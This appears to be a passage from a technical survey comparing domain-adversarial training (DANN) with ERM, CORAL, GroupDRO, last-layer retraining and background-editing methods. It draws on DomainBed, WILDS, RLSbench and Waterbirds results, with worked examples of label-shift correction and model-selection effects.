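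Oracle selection can also favour a method just because its results vary more. Suppose ERM's target accuracy across settings has a mean of 65% and a standard deviation of one point, while an adversarial method has a mean of 63% and a standard deviation of three points because some values of λ lower accuracy. A selection rule unrelated to target accuracy would give average scores of 65% and 63%. If both sets of accuracies are normally distributed, the best of 20 settings is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so oracle selection would put the adversarial method ahead, at 68.6% to ERM's 66.9%.

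### DomainBed

DomainBed's first version, from 2020, tested nine algorithms without giving any of them target data. They included ERM, DANN, a class-conditional DANN, invariant risk minimisation and two methods that match feature distributions without an adversary. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random settings for each algorithm and each choice of unseen environment. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

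"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" concludes that carefully implemented empirical risk minimization (ERM) reaches state-of-the-art accuracy on all seven datasets. This leaves little room for a large advantage from domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN) or the other seven algorithms. The paper also compares ERM with the best published result from any method on four of the datasets.

| Dataset | Best earlier result | ERM in DomainBed |
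|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 97.2% | 98.0% |
| PACS | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| VLCS | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Office-Home | 65.5% | 67.5% |

These gains partly reflect differences in experimental setup. Most earlier work on PACS and VLCS used an 18-layer network, while DomainBed used a 50-layer one and randomly changed the cropping and colour of the training images. A new method's lead over an old ERM score may therefore come from the network or the augmentation. Comparisons within DomainBed are fairer because every algorithm had the same network and the same number of trials.

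### WILDS with unlabelled data

DANN was designed to adapt using unlabelled target data, which DomainBed does not provide. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues tested DANN under conditions closer to that purpose in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021). WILDS is a collection of ten datasets whose environments differ in ways that occur in practice, such as tissue slides from different hospitals, satellite images from different regions and reviews by different customers. The extension added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of them. In six of the eight, some of the unlabelled data come from the target. In the other two, which contain wildlife photographs and online comments, the unlabelled data come from additional environments, so a method can learn from more variety but can't match the source to the target itself.

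For tumour detection in the Camelyon17 dataset, three hospitals supply the labelled training images. A fourth supplies labelled images for choosing the settings, and a fifth is the target, with 600,030 unlabelled images. This way of choosing settings falls between the source-based rules and the oracle, because it uses labels from a hospital outside the training set but none from the target.

Sagawa and colleagues compared domain-invariant methods, including DANN and CORAL, with self-training, which trains a network on its own predictions, and with self-supervised pretraining. Many methods did no better than ordinary supervised training, even with the extra data. The only clear successes were on Camelyon17 and a satellite image dataset. The successful methods relied heavily on data augmentation; the paper's two examples are a self-training method and a self-supervised one. Standard augmentation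 is less developed for text and molecules, which limits these methods on those types of data.

DANN does not need augmentation, but it does need a domain classifier, which is hard to train on some WILDS datasets. The molecule dataset has 437,929 labelled molecules from 120,084 groups with different chemical skeletons, and each group counts as an environment. A domain classifier with one output per group would have fewer than four labelled molecules per group on average. The hospital data instead have too few environments, since three training hospitals offer little evidence about which differences will recur at a new one.

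### Changing the class proportions

*RLSbench* (2023) is a benchmark for *relaxed label shift*, in which the class proportions change and the appearance of each class may also change. The methods receive unlabelled target data. When the class proportions stayed the same, popular adaptation methods often did better than a classifier trained only on the source. As the shift in proportions grew, their accuracy tended to decline, and under severe shifts it fell below that of the source-only classifier. The lower limits on the summed errors predict this pattern for methods that match overall distributions.

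Two corrections together reversed the result, and several methods, including a class-conditional version of DANN, then did significantly better than the source-only classifier. The first correction balances the training data by drawing each class equally often from the source and, using the network's own predictions, each predicted class about equally often from the target. The second adjusts the trained classifier to the estimated class proportions in the target.

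The second correction multiplies each predicted probability by the class's share in the target, divides it by the class's share in the training data, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a classifier has learned from balanced data that a patient with the lung sign has a 75% chance of disease. At hospital B, where 20% of patients have the disease, the corrected probability is

(0.75 × 0.2/0.5) / (0.75 × 0.2/0.5 + 0.25 × 0.8/0.5) = 43%

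For a patient without the sign, the probability of disease falls from 25% to 8%. The classifier now labels every patient healthy, so its accuracy rises from 75% to 80%, but it misses every case of disease. Under label shift, a classifier can therefore score higher on a benchmark by following the class proportions more closely, even if it gets no better evidence from the images.

Methods designed for relaxed label shift did worse than ordinary methods with the two corrections, and often failed to beat the source-only classifier. One of them was IW-CDANN, which applies importance weights to a class-conditional adversary. Tachet des Combes and colleagues had reported large gains from class weights, but they had used target labels to decide when to stop training.

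### Balanced digits and the number of target images

A 2026 comparison by Kim and colleagues includes conditions that suit DANN better. They trained on one digit dataset and adapted to another using either 100 or 10 unlabelled target images per digit. Drawing the same number of each digit keeps label shift small. They chose every method's settings using ten labelled target images per digit.

| Source and target | ERM | DANN, 1,000 target images | DANN, 100 | CORAL, 1,000 target images | CORAL, 100 |
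|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN to MNIST | 59.6% | 66.0% | 61.2% | 75.4% | 63.6% |
| MNIST to USPS | 63.4% | 82.0% | 74.3% | 90.4% | 85.4% |
| USPS to MNIST | 60.4% | 74.8% | 51.1% | 75.9% | 64.7% |

With 1,000 target images, DANN's accuracy was on average 13 points higher than ERM's. With 100, the average gain was one point, and in one of the three transfers DANN scored nine points lower than ERM. A domain classifier can easily memorise 100 images, and the gradient it passes to the feature extractor then reflects those particular images instead of the target as a whole.

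CORAL beat DANN in all six comparisons, though by only about a point in one of them. CORAL matches only covariances, which in theory is a weaker invariance requirement than DANN's, so the stronger requirement was not an advantage here. CDAN, which uses a conditional adversary, scored below DANN in five of the six comparisons, although the paper that introduced it reported higher accuracy than DANN on larger image collections.

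The selection rule was generous because, in the smaller test, there were as many labelled target images for choosing settings as unlabelled ones for adaptation. Someone with 100 labelled target images could add them to the training data, but the comparison does not include that option.

Kim and colleagues' own method does not match distributions. It extracts features with an ordinary network and trains ten simple classifiers on random subsamples of the source. It then trains a final classifier f on the target images, with a mixture of the ten classifiers' predictions as labels:

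minimise over f, maximise over β and z′: average of loss( f(z′), Σ_k β_k p_k(y|x) )

Here p_k is the prediction of the k-th classifier and β_k is its weight in the mixture. The features z′ may differ from the image's true features by a distance of up to ε₁, and the weights from equal shares by up to ε₂. The maximisation searches within these limits for the mixture and features that are hardest for f. A classifier that does well on these should depend less on the exact target sample. Accuracy on the digits ranged from 86.4% to 92.1%, and using a stronger adaptation method for the ten classifiers raised it further.

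### Targets with a single class

Kim and colleagues also ran tests with spurious features, in which DANN hurt performance. They divided each of three datasets into four groups by class and attribute, then used the rarest group as the target and the other three as the source. The target group was water birds on land in Waterbirds, blond men in CelebA (a dataset of celebrity photographs), and green zeros in a set of coloured zeros and ones.

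| | Waterbirds | CelebA | Coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled target images | 56 | 1,387 | 2,998 |
| ERM | 48.4% | 35.5% | 0.9% |
| DANN | 35.8% | 23.5% | 0.9% |
| CDAN | 46.2% | 24.6% | 1.2% |
| CORAL | 50.9% | 31.7% | 1.7% |
| Kim and colleagues, settings chosen with target labels | 87.3% | 85.0% | 7.5% |
| Kim and colleagues, settings chosen without target labels | 83.3% | 76.0% | 4.9% |

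DANN scored about 12 points below ERM on the first two datasets. On CelebA, all nine baselines that used unlabelled target images scored below ERM. The shortage of target images alone can't explain this, since CelebA had more of them than the larger digit test did.

The class proportions explain much of DANN's lower accuracy. In the Waterbirds source, 1,057 of the 4,739 images, or 22%, show water birds, but in the target all of them do. If the source and target features matched exactly and the classifier made no errors on the source, it would label 22% of the target images as water birds, giving an accuracy of 22%. DANN's 35.8% lies between this figure and ERM's 48.4%. The benchmark therefore tests severe label shift as well as spurious features, and it provides little evidence of how DANN handles spurious features when the class proportions are equal.

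Every green digit in the source is also a one, so the source labels contain no counterexample to the spurious rule "green means one". A network that learns colour first makes no errors on these digits that would push it to learn other features. Even Kim and colleagues' method got only 7.5% of the green zeros right. *Group distributionally robust optimisation* (GroupDRO), which trains for the worst-performing group, reached 3.4% with source labels alone and 73.1% when labelled target images were added to the training data.

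Low scores for DANN may partly reflect the choice of λ. When λ is close to zero, DANN is almost the same as ERM, so a good selection procedure with target labels should never choose a model that scores 12 points below ERM. Either the candidate settings did not include a low enough λ, or there were too few labelled images to identify it. When the target has one class, ten images per class means only ten images in total, and a score measured on them has a standard error of up to 16 percentage points.

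High scores are also hard to interpret when the target has only one class. A classifier that called every bird a water bird would score 100%. Choosing settings with target labels favors any shift toward predicting water birds, and the table does not show how many land birds these classifiers got wrong. This selection effect is not the main reason for Kim and colleagues' result, since their method kept most of its lead when settings were chosen without target labels.

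### Simpler remedies on the same images

Roder and Schweighofer compared several remedies on the full Waterbirds dataset and on a version without the 240 images that show a bird on the unexpected background. They describe DANN with the background as the domain label but did not test it. The closest method they tested is CORAL, which used the same background labels. The table gives accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

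| Method | With the 240 exceptions | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| CORAL | 78.4% | 22.0% |
| GroupDRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Changed backgrounds | 93.0% | 92.2% |

Adversarial training with the background as the domain label would conflict with accuracy on this dataset. Water birds appear in 1.6% of the training images with a land background and 85.2% of those with a water background. By the same argument as for the two hospitals, the error rates of any strictly invariant classifier on the two backgrounds sum to at least 0.84. To keep the classifier accurate, the weight λ would have to be low enough to leave most of the constraint unenforced.

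*Balanced sampling* removes this conflict by drawing all four combinations equally often, so that the background no longer predicts the bird. The drawback is that each of the 56 images of a water bird on land would appear about 62 times as often as each image of a land bird on land, and a large network can memorise 56 images.

GroupDRO adjusts the balance during training. It gives each group g a weight q_g and updates it after each step according to that group's loss L_g:

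q_g ← q_g exp(ηL_g) / Σ_h q_h exp(ηL_h)

With η = 0.01, a group whose loss stays one unit above another's gains about 1% in relative weight at each step, and after 100 steps its relative weight is 2.7 times as large. The method needs a group label for every training image, the same information an adversary would use.

*Last-layer retraining* trains the whole network with ERM, then freezes the feature extractor and retrains only the final layer on a set with equal numbers from each group. In Roder and Schweighofer's test, this raised worst-group accuracy by 16 points without changing the features. The ERM features must therefore have contained good evidence about the bird, and most of the problem was the weight the final layer gave to the background. Removing the background from the features, as an invariance constraint would, was unnecessary on this dataset.

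None of these methods works without some images of water birds on land or land birds on water. When every water bird is on water and every land bird is on land, the background label and the task label are the same variable, so removing one from the features also removes the other. This may be why CORAL did worse than ERM, and DANN would have the same problem. GroupDRO has only two groups to balance, and last-layer retraining has no balanced set to train on.

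Roder and Schweighofer created the missing combinations of birds and backgrounds by changing the backgrounds. They trained a small network to find the bird, using 287 images in which one person had roughly outlined the bird in just over four hours. They then cut out the birds, filled the holes left in the backgrounds, and pasted birds onto random backgrounds. Filling the holes with the background's average colour worked almost as well as using a generative model. On a vehicle dataset whose test backgrounds were swapped between classes, the method reached 87.2% worst-group accuracy, compared with 9.5% for ERM and 4.7% for CORAL.

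### When two papers disagree about the same method

*Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) gives different figures for some of the same remedies. MetaShift and NICO++ are collections of photographs in which an object's context changes. The scores are again for the worst group.

| Method | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++ |
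|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.8% | 61.3% | 74.9% |
| GroupDRO | 91.6% | 67.1% | 76.1% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.3% | 72.8% | 87.3% |
| Generated backgrounds | 92.5% | 81.7% | 87.4% |

GroupDRO beats ERM on Waterbirds by 21 points in the results that Yadav and colleagues report, and by 7 points in Roder and Schweighofer's. Model selection probably accounts for part of the difference. In the results with the 21-point lead, GroupDRO used group labels for validation as well as training. Roder and Schweighofer decided when to stop training by ordinary validation accuracy, which can be high even for a classifier that relies on the background. A comparison of DANN with GroupDRO could therefore come out very differently depending on which GroupDRO score it used.

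Yadav and colleagues' own method uses an image generator to make four new backgrounds for each training image. It trains the feature extractor to give similar features to the same object on different backgrounds, then trains the classifier with GroupDRO. This is also an invariance requirement, but it applies to pairs of images instead of whole distributions. Both images in a pair show the same bird, so matching their features can't swap the classes or conflict with the class proportions. When the researchers skipped the feature-matching stage and trained with GroupDRO directly on the generated images, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 92.5% to 89.6%.

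### Large pretrained models and the limits of editing images

Roder and Schweighofer also tested large models without any training on these datasets. CLIP, which matches images to text descriptions, had a worst-group accuracy of only 31.5% on Waterbirds. Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about images, reached 70.6% when the question included an instruction to ignore the background, and did much worse without it. On the hardest test with computer-generated images of dogs, where pairs of breeds swapped backgrounds between training and testing, CLIP reached 79.9% and the best trained method 66.7%. They attribute this result to the models' training data, which contains many dog images and no strong link between breed and background. Pretraining on a large collection therefore helps if the collection already breaks the spurious link, but a large collection won't necessarily do so for a new task.

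Methods that change the background work only if someone can locate the spurious feature and cut it out. A scanner's contrast and grain can't be cut out because they run through the whole X-ray, including the lungs. Domain-adversarial training needs only the name of the hospital for each image, so it can be used here, provided that the diseases occur in similar proportions at each hospital or that the sampling corrects for the difference.
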